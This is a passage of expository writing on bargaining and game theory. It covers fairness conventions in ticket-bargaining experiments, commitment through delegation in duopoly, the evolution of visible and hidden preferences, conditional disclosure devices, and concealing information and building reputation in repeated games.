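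Crawford explains these results with a game Nash introduced in 1953, in which two players simultaneously demand shares. If the demands total no more than the 100 tickets available, each player gets what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 are an equilibrium, because a player who asked for less would get fewer tickets and one who asked for more would get none. Each player can know the other's objective exactly and still not know what the other will demand.

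Players can solve this problem if they share an idea of what is fair. If neither knows both prizes, an equal split of the tickets is the obvious choice. Equal expected winnings becomes another candidate when both players know both prizes, and it conflicts with the equal split. Roth proposed in 1985 that disagreements happen when the players insist on different candidates.

In a simple version of this explanation, the $5 player demands 80 or 50 tickets and the $20 player demands 50 or 20. In some equilibria one player always gives way, but in another both randomise. In that equilibrium, the $20 player demands 50 with probability 3/8, which makes the $5 player indifferent between a sure 50 and a 5/8 chance of 80. The $5 player demands 80 with probability 3/5, which likewise makes the $20 player indifferent. They fail to agree with probability 3/8 × 3/5, or 22.5%. This is close to the average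 disagreement rate of about 24% in the four conditions where the $5 player knew both prizes.

The close match shouldn't be taken too seriously. When both players give way in this version, they claim only 70 tickets and waste the other 30. If they split those 30 equally instead, the predicted rate of disagreement falls to about 10%. Crawford also notes that a later, more comprehensive experiment raised problems for Roth's explanation.

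Roth and Schoumaker found stronger evidence that expectations matter. They had students with prizes of $40 and $10 play 25 games each. Two of the three groups played their first 15 games against a computer, thinking it was other people. The computer's demands trained one group to expect a 50–50 split and the other to expect 80 tickets for the $10 player. The students then played ten games against members of their own group, after seeing how each opponent had behaved in the last five training games. The third group, a control, played only against people.

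In those last ten games, the $40 players averaged 49.7 tickets per agreement in the group trained on 50–50, 43.2 in the control group and 27.3 in the group trained on 80–20. These differences didn't fade over the ten games, because each group's members acted on their expectations and so kept making them come true. Each group had only ten students, but all three played the same game with the same prizes, so different objectives can't explain the result.

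Less information about payoffs can make it easier to coordinate. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* studies people who try to coordinate without communicating but prefer different outcomes. Cues that have nothing to do with the payoffs, such as labels, helped them more when they didn't know the exact payoffs.

### Offers when the amount is hidden

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. Knowing the size of the sum should not change the responder's decision.

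Croson (1996), in *Information in Ultimatum Games*, had Harvard students divide $10. When responders knew the total, proposers offered an average of $4.50, and responders rejected 7% of offers. When responders saw the offer in dollars but not the total, proposers offered an average of only $3.57, and responders accepted the lower offers. Many of the proposers who seemed generous when the total was known may therefore have been worried about rejection. But $3.57 is far more than a purely selfish proposer would need to offer a purely selfish responder.

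Croson also varied whether proposers stated their offers in dollars or as percentages. A responder who knows that the total is $10 learns the same thing from "40%" as from "$4", but responders who knew the total reported higher minimum demands when offers were percentages. Croson suggests that percentages draw attention to fairness. If so, two counterparties with the same information could still act differently because it was presented to them differently.

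Other experiments have found similar effects. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, found that offers and the probability of rejection rose when responders knew the total. Telling responders the average offer in other pairs had about as large an effect. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* varies each side's information separately and reports results in line with earlier studies, in which less information generally meant lower offers and fewer rejections.

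Hiding the total can therefore help both sides avoid a costly rejection, while giving the proposer a larger share. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns a different kind of ignorance. A responder who has seen an offer of $3.57 knows what accepting it would pay, but a buyer in a double auction must bid before she knows whether a trade is possible.

### Several issues at once

Real negotiations often cover several issues, and the parties may not know which ones to include in a deal. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, ran an experiment in which pairs negotiated over three items, about half of which were worth trading. Both players knew either the gain from trading each item (complete information), only the total gain from the best possible deal (intermediate information), or neither. Some pairs could make offers for bundles of items, while others had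 to negotiate a separate price for each.

In theory, knowing the total gain is enough to reach the best deal if players can offer bundles. Suppose three items cost a seller 20, 10 and 15, and are worth 40, 20 and 5 to a buyer. The best deal is to trade only the first two items, which creates a total gain of 60 − 30 = 30. A seller who knows this total, but none of the buyer's values, can ask for two thirds of it by pricing every bundle at its cost plus 20. The buyer would pay 50 for the first two items and gain 10. She would gain nothing from the first item alone or from all three, and she would lose on any other bundle. She therefore chooses the best deal without revealing her values.

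The experiment largely supported this. Intermediate information led to nearly the same outcomes as complete information when players could offer bundles. When they had to negotiate item by item, it led to nearly the same outcomes as no information, and to somewhat fewer agreements. A counterparty may therefore need to know only one number about a player's objective, as long as the rules let it use that number.

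Knowing the total didn't always help. Players who knew it reached more agreements when there was little to gain, which is where theory predicts private values do the most damage. When there was a lot to gain, they more often held out for better terms and risked getting nothing. They also disagreed about whether an equal split was appropriate. Fairness played no role when players didn't know the total, presumably because they couldn't tell what an equal share was.

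Successful bargainers in all three information conditions tended to take turns making offers, each closing half the gap between the previous two offers. For example, if a seller asks for 80 and a buyer offers 40, the seller then asks for 60. This convention depends only on the offers, which both sides can see. It doesn't guarantee an equal division of the gains, since a buyer who starts with a very low offer pulls the midpoint down.

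### Fairness as a motive and as a convention

The ticket experiments refute a combination of assumptions, and it isn't clear which one is wrong. *Nash Bargaining* points out that the prediction depends on players caring only about their own payoffs. Lottery tickets remove the effect of risk attitudes, but a player may still mind that the other could win four times as much. If players do mind, hiding a prize hides part of what they are bargaining over, so their objectives are not common knowledge. Even when both prizes are public, neither player knows how much the other cares about equal winnings. Some of the disagreements might then be ordinary failures due to private values, like those in the double auction.

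Crawford prefers to treat fairness as a convention that helps selfish players coordinate. The $20 players who concealed their prize don't seem to have been trying to be fair. The $5 players who accepted 50–50 despite their suspicions seem to have wanted to avoid a disagreement and to have had no other split they could propose, given what they knew.

This can't explain why responders reject offers in the ultimatum game. A responder has already seen the offer and has nothing left to coordinate, so one who turns down $2 out of $10 must want something other than money. Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that their results fit a dislike of departures from a norm of equity, but not theories in which people simply dislike differences in income. If they are right, a proposer who wants to predict the response needs to know what the responder regards as normal, as well as how much the responder values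 money.

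## Observed objectives as commitments

If proposers know that a responder will turn down $2 out of $10, they will offer her more, so her dislike of unfair offers earns her money. If they don't know, she gets the low offer, rejects it and ends up with nothing. Until a player acts, its objective can affect the counterparty only through what the counterparty knows or believes about it.

A player can therefore gain by taking on an objective other than its own payoff, as long as others can see that objective. One way to take on such an objective is to have someone else play. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the use of commitment devices to Schelling and gives the example of a player who hands the game to an agent with irreversible instructions.

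### Instructions to a manager

Suppose both firms in the Cournot duopoly have a unit cost of 3, and both know it. Each produces 3 and earns 9. The owner of firm 1 then hires a manager and tells him, in front of firm 2, to maximise what profit would be if the unit cost were k. The manager's best output is (12 − k − q2)/2 and firm 2's is still (9 − q1)/2, so firm 1 produces 5 − 2k/3. The owner still pays the real cost of 3, and her profit is highest when k is 0.75.

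| | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms maximise profit | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Manager 1 acts as if cost were 0.75, and firm 2 knows | 4.5 | 2.25 | 10.125 | 5.06 |
| Manager 1 acts as if cost were 0.75, and firm 2 doesn't know | 4.125 | 3 | 7.73 | 5.63 |
| Both managers act as if cost were 1.2, and both know | 3.6 | 3.6 | 6.48 | 6.48 |

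In the second row, firm 2 expects a large output from firm 1 and cuts its own. Firm 1 does as well as if it could move first. In the third row, firm 2 has no reason to cut its output, so firm 1 produces too much and gets nothing in return.

An owner can give such an instruction through the manager's pay. Vickers (1985) considered managers who care about output as well as profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied pay that depends on profit and sales revenue. A manager who maximises α times profit plus 1 − α times revenue counts only a fraction α of the firm's costs. If α is 0.25, he treats a unit cost of 3 as if it were 0.75.

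If both owners do this, the best instruction for each, given the other's, is to act as if the cost were 1.2. Both then earn 6.48, less than the 9 they would earn without managers. But an owner who had its manager use the true cost while the other chose 1.2 would earn only 5.76, so neither gains by stopping alone.

Fershtman and Judd found that owners distort their managers' incentives in the opposite direction when firms compete in prices. In the price-setting market from earlier, where each firm sells 4 minus its own price plus its rival's, two firms with a cost of 3 each charge 7 and earn 16. If both owners choose their instructions optimally, each tells the manager to act as if the cost were 7. The firms then each charge 11 and earn 32, at the buyers' expense. In this market, a rival that sees an instruction to price higher raises its own price too.

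With other contracts, quantity-setting owners can also avoid the outcome in the fourth row. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) prove that if the contracts are common knowledge, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if play after every possible pair of contracts is also in equilibrium.

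In the duopoly, the best equal outcome for the owners is for each firm to produce 2.25 and earn 10.125. Each owner might pay her manager a bonus for reaching that profit and nothing extra for exceeding it, so neither manager gains by producing more. If owner 1 switched to an ordinary profit-maximising contract, manager 2 could still earn his bonus by producing 4.5, which would leave firm 1 with a profit of 5.06. The bonus contract relies on managers choosing the smaller output when a larger one would also earn the bonus.

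### When the rival can't see the instruction

The aggressive instruction works only if firm 2 can see it. Suppose firm 2 couldn't see it but guessed that firm 1's owner had given it, and so produced 2.25. The owner would then do better to tell her manager in private to maximise true profit, because he would produce 3.375 and earn the firm 11.39 instead of 10.125. Firm 2 can work this out, so it won't assume that the aggressive instruction was given, and both firms produce 3. A public contract has the same weakness if the owner can secretly rewrite it.

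Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, shows that unobservable contracts don't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent and that the owner and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions will typically fail. A contract written only to motivate the agent or share risk may then also commit him.

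For example, suppose everyone knows that firm 1's costs are too hard to audit, so its owner can pay her manager only on revenue. The manager acts as if the cost were zero. He produces 5, firm 2 produces 2, and firm 1 earns 10. Firm 2 hasn't seen the contract, but it can infer the terms from what it knows about the owner's problem.

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations where unobserved delegation helps players even when they could play the game themselves. The benefit depends on whether the agent receives incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation.

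The duopoly shows how the last of these can matter. Suppose firm 1's owner orders her manager to produce a fixed amount, and firm 2 sees the order with probability r. In equilibrium she orders 9/(3 − r) units, which rises from 3 when the order is secret to 4.5 when it is public. If r is 1/2, she orders 3.6 units, firm 2 produces 2.7, and firm 1 earns 9.72. Firm 1's gain over a secret order is then nearly two thirds of what it would gain from a public one.

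### Seeing a commitment through noise

In that example firm 2 either sees the order exactly or doesn't see it at all. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, considered a second player who always observes the first player's move, but imperfectly, and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage.

Suppose firm 1 moves first and can produce 3 or 4.5, while firm 2 can produce 3 or 2.25. Firm 1's profit comes first in each cell.

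| | Firm 2 produces 3 | Firm 2 produces 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 produces 3 | 9, 9 | 11.25, 8.44 |
| Firm 1 produces 4.5 | 6.75, 4.5 | 10.13, 5.06 |

If firm 2 sees firm 1's output, firm 1 produces 4.5 and firm 2 produces 2.25. Suppose instead that firm 2 only gets a report of firm 1's output, which is right 99% of the time. If firm 2 is certain that firm 1 produces 4.5, it will dismiss a report of 3 as an error and still produce 2.25, so firm 1 would rather produce 3 and earn 11.25. If firm 2 is certain that firm 1 produces 3, it will dismiss a report of 4.5, and firm 1 gains nothing by producing 4.5. In the only equilibrium where neither firm randomises, both produce 3, as they would if they moved at the same time.

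*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* argues that this depends on ruling out mixed strategies. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the example, firm 1 produces 4.5 with probability 0.99. A report of 3 is then as likely to be false as true, which leaves firm 2 indifferent. Firm 2 responds to that report by producing 3 about 51% of the time, which makes firm 1 indifferent too. Firm 1 earns about 10.11, almost all of the original 10.13.

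The example has another mixed equilibrium in which firm 1 nearly always produces 3, so the reply needs a reason to expect the first equilibrium. The paper provides that reason with a theory of equilibrium selection. Experimental evidence also supports the reply. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of different quality, and found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

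The second player may also choose how closely to observe the first. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the second player in a contest pay for a more precise signal, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. Bagwell's argument is therefore a good reason not to take a commitment's value for granted, but it does not justify assuming that a commitment observed with slight noise is worthless.

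### Visible preferences under selection

In the second row of the first table, the firm that doesn't maximise its profit earns twice as much as the one that does. This is at odds with Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that firms which don't maximise profit will be driven out of the market. If visible aggression is profitable, selection could favour it even if nobody chooses such an objective deliberately.

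Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, credit Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari with the *indirect evolutionary approach* to this question. A *material game* determines the players' evolutionary fitness, but the players maximise subjective objectives that may differ from fitness. Objectives that lead to higher fitness become more common. An objective is stable if a population that has it can resist a few entrants with a different one.

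Suppose members of a large population meet in random pairs to play the duopoly. They see each other's objectives, and each maximises its own profit plus β times the other's. A positive β represents altruism and a negative one spite. The stable value of β is −1/3, at which everyone produces 3.375 and earns 7.59, less than the 9 they would earn if nobody were spiteful. Spite survives because it has the same effect as an aggressive manager, and a player without it would have to produce less.

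*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, reviews earlier results of this kind. In one simple game, altruism is stable if each player's action benefits the other, and spite is stable if it harms the other. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel let players add almost any "disposition" to their fitness, and found that in a wide variety of games, selection doesn't eliminate dispositions.

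These results restrict the objectives entrants can have. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) allowed every possible objective in games with finitely many actions. They found that when players see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning it gives a pair the highest payoffs they can reach together.

The argument uses an entrant who is indifferent between all outcomes, and so is willing to do anything. In the spiteful population, such entrants could produce 3.375 when they meet an incumbent, as incumbents do, and earn 7.59. When they recognise each other, they could produce 2.25 and earn 10.125. Incumbents earn 7.59 against everyone, so the entrants spread. Biologists and economists call this a *secret handshake*.

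### Preferences that nobody can see

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya find that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. If everyone produces the efficient 2.25, an entrant who maximises profit produces 3.375 and earns 11.39, because incumbents can't recognise it and don't respond. An entrant can also do better than the spiteful population, which produces 3.375, by producing 2.81 and earning 7.91 instead of 7.59. If everyone produces 3, an entrant who produces any other amount earns less than 9. The complexity-cost paper notes that Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, as well as Ely and Yilankaya, had already shown in 2001 that evolution can lead players away from the material equilibrium only if they know something about each other's objectives.

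Between these extremes, a player might see the other's preferences with some probability. Wang and Wu report that the two conclusions still hold when this probability is close to one or close to zero. An important exception is that an inefficient material equilibrium can become unstable with an arbitrarily small chance of observation, even if it is *strict*, meaning that anyone who deviates alone loses by it.

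In the duopoly, for example, suppose everyone initially produces 3, and each player has a 1% chance of learning exactly what the other wants. Now add entrants who produce 2.9 when they recognise another entrant and 3 otherwise. Each cut in output lowers the profit of the entrant who makes it by 0.01 but raises the other entrant's by about 0.30. Entrants therefore earn slightly more than incumbents, who never benefit from these cuts.

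Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if the signal about the other player's preferences is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often players receive the signal. Entrants with such a signal would often cut their output by mistake when facing an incumbent. If entrants were rare enough, they would lose more from these mistakes than they gained from meeting each other.

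### Meeting one's own kind

Hidden preferences can still depart from self-interest if players tend to meet others like themselves. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) studied matching in which this tendency has a fixed strength, σ. A rare entrant meets another entrant with probability σ and an incumbent otherwise. If incumbents produce y and the entrant produces x, its expected profit is

(1 − σ)(9 − x − y)x + σ(9 − 2x)x

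An output is stable if no entrant can do better against it. In the duopoly, the stable output is 9/(3 + σ) per player. If σ is 0, this is the usual 3. If σ is 1/2, each player produces 2.57 and earns 9.92.

Alger and Weibull call a player who maximises this expression *homo moralis*. The first term is the player's own profit, and the second is what it would earn if its counterparty acted the same way. They interpret this second term as a Kantian concern. As Wang and Wu describe the result, evolution favours players who give this concern a weight equal to σ. Such a player does well without needing to influence its counterparty, because the counterparty often has the same preferences.

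Wang and Wu instead let players choose their partners. In their model, evolution need not favour purely selfish players, who can get stuck in inefficient equilibria. It also need not favour players who maximise the pair's total payoff, because they may accept too small a share of it. If preferences are visible, players who put efficiency first and their own share second do well, because they can find each other and split the gains equally. If preferences are hidden, this can fail, because a proposed new partner may only appear to share their preferences and will then play differently.

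A second type prevails even then. These players get utility only from partners of their own type, and maximise the total with them. They lose nothing by leaving a bad match for a partner who may turn out to be of another type. However, players in this model match by public labels and know how common each type is under each label, so their preferences are only partly hidden.

### The cost of a complicated strategy

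A player can ignore other players' preferences even when everyone can see them. The complexity-cost paper adds players who always take the same action, whatever the other player wants. In the duopoly, a player who always produces 3.375 can enter the spiteful population and earn the same 7.59 as everyone else, so selection no longer keeps the population spiteful. The paper proves that, in a class of symmetric games, preferences that were uniquely stable without such players are no longer uniquely stable with them.

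It then adds a penalty for complexity. In a single game, working out a response to each opponent takes more effort than repeating one action. With even a small penalty for that effort, the only stable strategy is the fixed action of the ordinary material equilibrium, which in the duopoly would be to produce 3.

The comparison can change when there are several games, because a player with fixed actions needs a separate action for each game, while a player with a general objective can use it in all of them. In the paper's simulations, populations played two games. When each extra action cost enough, the population converged to players who cared about each other's payoffs, unless the games were so similar that one action would do for both. In games where actions mostly benefited the other player, this convergence raised total payoffs to the highest level in the simulations. In games where actions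 mostly harmed the other player, payoffs ended up nearly as low as possible.

Complexity costs also block the secret handshake in a single game, because a player that both imitates incumbents and cooperates with its own kind needs a more complicated strategy than a player that does only one of these. Inefficient outcomes can then survive even if everyone sees everyone's preferences. The paper acknowledges that the cost of extra actions in its simulations may look unrealistically high compared with the cost of reasoning, but argues that learning a new rule for every situation may well cost more over a lifetime than developing a general way to decide.

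The paper's assumption that preferences are known seems harder to defend. The paper bases it partly on Kalai and Lehrer's result on learning in repeated games, but that result is about predicting an opponent's behaviour, which a player can often do without learning the opponent's objective. The paper also acknowledges that players often have reasons to send deceptive signals.

### Disclosing information on conditions

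A player who could prove its objective might still prefer to hide it, because the counterparty could misuse the information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies players who can reveal private information on the condition that the other side has committed to using it in an acceptable way.

Their example is a dispute over territory, like Fearon's. Country 1 proposes a division, and the countries fight if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 could attack that weak point whether or not there is a war. Inspectors who came to assess the army would find the weak point too.

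Suppose the territory is worth 1 and fighting costs each country 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.6 if strong and 0.3 if weak, so its expected payoff from war is 0.5 if strong and 0.2 if weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 0.2 chance that country 2 is strong. Like state A in Fearon's example, country 1 does best to risk a war. It demands 0.8, which only a weak country 2 accepts, and its expected payoff is 0.7.

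A strong country 2 could admit inspectors, and country 1 would then demand 0.5. But if an attack on the weak point would reduce country 2's payoff by a further 0.2 and benefit country 1, country 2 would end up with 0.3, so it does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

Each country now submits a *device*, which can read the other's device and bind its owner to a course of action. Country 2's device admits inspectors only if country 1's device binds country 1 to leave the weak point alone and to demand 0.8 from a weak country 2 and 0.45 from a strong one. There is no war. A strong country 2 gets 0.55 instead of 0.5, a weak one still gets 0.2, and country 1's expected payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.73.

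DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs of such games are exactly those that meet two conditions. First, some joint plan, which may depend on everyone's types, must produce them. Second, each type of each player must expect at least as much as it could get, without knowing the others' types, if the others punished it. Any efficient outcome that meets the second condition can therefore occur in equilibrium.

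In the equilibrium they construct, each device checks whether the others are the expected ones. If so, it discloses its owner's type and carries out the plan. If one player submits a different device, the other devices share their information among themselves, withhold it from that player and punish the deviation. The deviating player therefore can't use the others' information to soften the punishment.

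Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can't verify each other's types. Her equilibria must be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player wants to lie about its type. In the example, a weak country 2 would like to pass for a strong one and get 0.55, but inspection makes that impossible. Verification can also make efficient trade possible in the settings of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

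The result needs strong assumptions. The players' types come from a common prior, the players can prove their types but can't fake the proof, and their devices are readable and binding. The players can also condition their actions on a shared random signal. If priors differed, a player might deviate because it thought a punishment would hurt it less than the others expected.

Devices that recognise only one exact counterpart would also be fragile, since a harmless difference would trigger punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct computer programs that judge one another by what they do. Each program simulates the others to see whether they disclose and cooperate. To stop the simulations from going on forever, each cooperates without checking the others' actions with a small probability ε, and a shared signal makes the programs do this together. A deviating player can gain at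 most

u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

where u is the highest payoff in the game. If ε is 0.01, this is about 2% of u.

A program still has to prove that the code it shows is the code that runs, and showing the code may reveal the private information it was meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that software agents could send copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what the devices allowed. They say that neither AI systems nor human institutions had these abilities at the time of writing. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical.

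The players would also have to aim for the same agreement. In the example, a strong country 2 could get anything from 0.5 to 0.7 of the territory without either side preferring war. If one country's device were set to accept only 0.55 and the other's only 0.65, each would treat the other as a deviator, and they could still end up at war.

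## Concealing an objective in repeated play

A player who never states its objective can still reveal it through its actions. In a game played only once, this does the player no harm, because the counterparty has no later move in which to use what it learns. When the players meet repeatedly, an informed player has to weigh what it gains by using its information now against what it will lose later by revealing that information.

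### Using information or keeping it

Aumann and Michael Maschler founded the theory of such games in the 1960s. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives an example in which the column player pays the row player the amount shown.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| State A, row plays top | 1 | 0 |
| State A, row plays bottom | 0 | 0 |
| State B, row plays top | 0 | 0 |
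| State B, row plays bottom | 0 | 1 |

The two states are equally likely, and the state never changes. Only the row player learns the state. The players see each other's actions, but the column player doesn't see what it has paid.

If they play once, the row player should play top in state A and bottom in state B. It then gets 1 in one of the two states, whichever column its opponent picks, so it averages 1/2. The column player can hold the row player to that average by choosing left or right at random, so the value of the game is 1/2.

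Over many rounds, this strategy does badly. Once the column player has seen top, it knows that the state is A, plays right from then on and pays nothing more. The row player does better by tossing a coin to choose its action in every round, whatever the state, so that its actions reveal nothing. A column player who picks left then pays only if the state is A and the coin gives top, which has a probability of 1/4. The probability of paying is the same for right. Over 100 rounds, the row player earns 25 on average by ignoring its information and 0.5 by using it at once.

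If both players know which round is the last, the row player can toss a coin in each of the first 99 rounds and use its information in the 100th, when its opponent can no longer respond. This earns 25.25 in total. Revealing the information gradually might earn more, but Renault's proof implies that the row player can't guarantee an average of more than 1/4 + 1/√T over T rounds, so the average advantage of knowing the state disappears as T grows.

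### The best amount to reveal

In some games, the informed player should reveal part of what it knows. Let p be the column player's probability for state A, and let u(p) be the value of a single round if the row player ignores its information. In the game above, the payoffs are then p at top left and 1 − p at bottom right. The row player does best to play top with probability 1 − p, which guarantees it

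u(p) = p(1 − p)

The row player can change p by letting its actions depend on the state. It can produce any set of beliefs that average to the original p. For example, it could move the column player's belief from 1/2 to 3/4 half the time and to 1/4 the other half. But u is 3/16 at both of these beliefs, compared with 1/4 at 1/2, so the row player would lose by doing this.

Another of Renault's examples has three columns:

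| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, row plays top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State A, row plays bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State B, row plays top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State B, row plays bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the row player reveals the state, the column player plays middle in state A and left in state B, and pays nothing. If the row player reveals nothing, the column player plays right and pays nothing on average. But the row player can choose top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, then repeat that choice forever. After seeing top, the column player believes state A has probability 3/4. It then pays an average of 3 per round if it plays left, and 1 if it plays middle or right. Bottom works the same way, so the row player gets an average of at least 1 per round.

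Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of every such game is

cav u(p) = the largest possible Σ λ_s · u(p_s), where Σ λ_s · p_s = p

The p_s are the beliefs the row player might produce, and the λ_s are their probabilities. As a function of p, this is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. In the first game u is already concave, so the row player should reveal nothing.

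The row player can't do better than this because its opponent's belief converges. A Bayesian's expected future belief equals their current belief, and a sequence of probabilities with this property converges. Once the belief has almost stopped changing, the row player is hardly using its information, so it earns at most about u evaluated at the final belief. The possible final beliefs average to p, which gives the formula.

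Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, extend part of this result to payoffs that depend on long-run behaviour in other ways, such as those of an investor who cares about fluctuations in profit as well as average profit. They prove that the informed player can still guarantee cav u(p) and no more, and needs to reveal information only once, at the start. But the opponent may need to know the informed player's strategy to hold it to this amount, because the opponent can't otherwise work out what the informed player's actions reveal. In some of these games, no single strategy for the opponent works against everything the informed player might do.

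The informed player also needs to know what its opponent believes. Castellon Koltun and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Sylvain Sorin and Shmuel Zamir that an infinitely repeated game may have no value when one player knows the state but not its opponent's belief about it. This is because the most the informed player can guarantee itself may be less than the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to.

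The same information may also be useful in several games at once, a problem that *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) analyses. Suppose the row player plays both of Renault's games simultaneously, with the same state, and its opponents can watch both. The partial revelation that earns 1 in the three-column game lowers its earnings in the other from 1/4 to 3/16. It should still partially reveal its information, since revealing nothing would earn only 1/4 in total.

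### A reputation for fighting

In Renault's first game, the row player hides its objective by acting the same way in both states. A player can also hide its objective by imitating a player with a different one. The standard setting for this is Reinhard Selten's *chain-store game*, in which an incumbent firm operates in several markets and faces a different potential entrant in each, one after another. If an entrant enters, the incumbent can give way or start a price war. Everyone sees what happened in earlier markets.

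Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, add a small chance that the incumbent is a tough type that likes to fight. With one choice of numbers, the payoffs in each market are:

| | Entrant | Ordinary incumbent | Tough incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent gives way | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent fights | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

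If everyone knows that the incumbent is ordinary, the incumbent can't deter anyone. It will give way in the last market because there are no later entrants to deter, so the last entrant comes in whatever happened before. Fighting in the second-last market therefore wouldn't deter the last entrant, so the incumbent gives way there too, and that market's entrant comes in. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first.

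Now let p be the probability that the incumbent is tough. An entrant gets b if the incumbent gives way and b − 1 if it fights, so it should come in if the chance of a fight is less than b, which is 1/2 here. Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium follows from working backwards:

1. In the last market, only a tough incumbent fights. The chance of a fight is p, so the entrant comes in if p is below b.
2. With two markets left and p below b, an ordinary incumbent can't always give way. A fight would then prove that it was tough and keep the last entrant out, so it would be worth 2 and cost only 1. It can't always fight either, because a fight would then reveal nothing and the last entrant would come in anyway. It therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises p to exactly b, which leaves the last entrant indifferent.
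3. By Bayes' rule, a fight raises the probability of a tough incumbent to p/f, where f is the total chance of a fight. Setting p/f equal to b gives f = p/b. The entrant comes in if f is below b, which means that p is below b².
4. With n markets left, a fight has to raise p to b^(n−1), so f = p/b^(n−1). The entrant comes in if p is below b^n.

If p starts at 0.1, entrants stay out while four or more markets remain, because (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625 is below p. They enter once three remain, because (1/2)³ = 0.125 is above p. In a chain of 20 markets, an ordinary incumbent keeps the first 17 to itself without fighting and earns 34 from them. It would earn nothing if everyone knew its type.

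With three markets left, the entrant expects a fight with probability 0.4 and enters. An ordinary incumbent fights a third of the time. If it fights, entrants raise p, their probability that it is a type that always fights, to 0.25. The next entrant then stays out with probability 1/2. That chance is worth 1 to the incumbent on average, which equals what it loses by fighting.

Even when p, the probability that the incumbent is tough, is only one in a thousand, entrants stay out until nine markets remain.

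### What entrants have to doubt

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) traces Selten's result to the assumption that the incumbent's best response to entry is common knowledge. In the paper's model, every incumbent that chooses whether to fight would rather share any single market than fight, but entrants see a small chance that the incumbent follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Milgrom and Roberts find that an incumbent willing to fight with a certain number of markets left is also willing to fight with more left. As the chance of a fixed rule shrinks towards zero, a fight can still deter later entrants, but fights become very rare, so a lack of observed price wars is only weak evidence that reputation doesn't matter.

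Kreps and Wilson report Paul Milgrom's remark that entrants may stay out even if every one of them knows that the incumbent is ordinary. It is enough for each entrant to be unsure whether the others know, because it then fears that the incumbent will fight to impress them. Even an incumbent that knows that all the entrants know may fight, so that later entrants think it is unsure whether they know.

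If the entrant's payoffs are also private and the same entrant can come in repeatedly, both sides have a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, an ordinary entrant may keep coming in and an ordinary incumbent may keep fighting, both losing money while each hopes the other will give up first. Concealing its objective can therefore help an incumbent against entrants that are unsure of it, but lead to a costly fight against one that is also bluffing.

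These predictions depend on which unusual type the players think they might face. Rasmusen describes a result by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin for any two-player game repeated enough times without discounting. By giving a small probability to the right kind of irrational player, a modeller can produce almost any average payoffs above the minimum that each player can secure. The chain-store model therefore explains deterrence only if people actually suspect that incumbents like to fight, and not that they have some other quirk.

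### Experiments on reputation

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tests the theory with a lending game. A lender decides whether to lend, and if so, the borrower either repays or keeps the money. The same borrower plays eight rounds. Most borrowers earned more by keeping the money, but the experimenters gave a few of them payoffs that made repaying better. In theory, ordinary borrowers should repay at first, to pass for borrowers who prefer to repay, and default more and more often towards the end.

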